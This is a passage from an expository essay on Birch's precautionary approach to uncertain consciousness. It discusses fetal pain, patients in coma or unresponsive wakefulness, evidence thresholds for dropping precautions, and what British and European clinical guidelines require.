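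These replies will not persuade someone who believes that any human being with feelings has a right to life, and Birch does not claim that they settle the ethics of abortion. They do show that a person can support pain relief for a fetus without having to support a ban. Birch also argues that tying the legal limit to experience would let new research push the limit ever earlier. This is a reason to worry about the consequences of such a law, but it does not show that experience is irrelevant.

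### What would count as showing otherwise

"Until shown otherwise" has no meaning if nothing could ever show otherwise. Branding describes a dispute between philosophers who think an animal without enough markers of consciousness is probably not conscious and others who think missing markers aren't evidence either way. The second view is most plausible for animals whose consciousness might work very differently from ours. It is less plausible for an injured adult, whose brain once produced experience in the ordinary human way, though the injury may have changed how it does so.

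Birch calls for precautions only when there is positive evidence for a realistic possibility of feeling, so he does not require proof that feeling is absent. Nobody can prove with certainty that a brain-dead patient feels nothing, but scientists agree that a spinal cord alone is not enough for feeling, and he accepts this as enough reason to treat the patient as dead. His precautions also don't apply to an embryo with no brainstem.

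The threshold rule provides a standard for everyone in between. To drop a precaution, a doctor needs evidence that lowers the probability of experience below the threshold for that precaution, but she doesn't need proof that the patient has no experience. Because each precaution has its own threshold, evidence that justifies stopping a risky drug may not justify talking carelessly at the bedside. The kind of evidence that could lower the probability enough depends on the person's state.

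| State | Evidence against experience now | Evidence against the capacity for it |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | An immediate report of "nothing" on waking, after strong slow waves at the back of the cortex | None to be expected in a healthy sleeper |
| Coma | Repeated negative results from different kinds of test, after sedatives have worn off | Brain death |
| Unresponsive wakefulness | The same, including a low PCI at several sites with good stimulation | Widespread destruction of the cortex, if experience needs it |
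| Newborn | Absence of a marker that researchers have shown to be reliable in babies, which none yet is | Proof that experience needs a structure or process that newborns lack |
| Fetus | Proof that it is always in a sleep-like state without dreams | Before about 12 weeks, the lack of working midbrain structures; before about 24, the lack of thalamocortical connections, if experience needs them |

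The same evidence about a patient in unresponsive wakefulness can settle one decision but not another. In the earlier example, a low PCI reduced a 20% chance of experience to between 1% and 10%, depending on how many aware patients the test misses. If that patient grimaces, and the grimace has a 60% chance of meaning pain if she has experience, the chance that she is in pain is between 0.6% and 6%. The 5% threshold falls within that range, so a cautious doctor would still treat her.

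The assumption should also go no further than the evidence or the decision requires. *Can she hear me?* proposes that staff consider all patients with disorders of consciousness capable of existential distress, such as fear or despair about their condition. The film study gives some reason to think that a patient who can follow a plot has this capacity, but there is no comparable evidence for most unresponsive patients or for newborns. Staff can still offer company, music and explanations, because these take little effort. Nobody should cite an assumed rich inner life as a reason to prolong or end a patient's treatment.

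### What current guidelines require

The Royal College of Physicians' 2020 British guidelines come close to Birch's view. Staff must monitor all patients with prolonged disorders of consciousness for pain, and should take grimacing, moaning and similar behaviour as signs of discomfort "at least until there is clear evidence to the contrary". Birch objects to this exception because nobody can say what clear evidence would be. The guidelines do not define it, though the threshold rule would. They still require a formal diagnosis of vegetative or minimally conscious state, although their detailed advice on practical care does not depend on it.

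The European Academy of Neurology recommends using brain imaging and EEG whenever feasible, and classifying a patient by the highest level of consciousness that behaviour or any of these tests indicates. This rule suits decisions about pain relief, where missing an aware patient is the worse error. But each added test increases the chance of a false alarm. If three tests each wrongly identify 5% of unaware patients as aware, and their errors are independent, about 14% of unaware patients will pass at least one. A family deciding about life support should therefore know which test produced the result and how often that test is wrong.

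Wang and colleagues describe advice that doctors should combine several kinds of evidence when a patient remains comatose after a cardiac arrest, and keep observing and testing if the first results are inconclusive. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists concluded in 2022 that there is no basis for giving fetuses pain relief before an abortion in the first or second trimester. Birch complains that its report did not mention Derbyshire and Bockmann's paper, although Derbyshire was in the working group.
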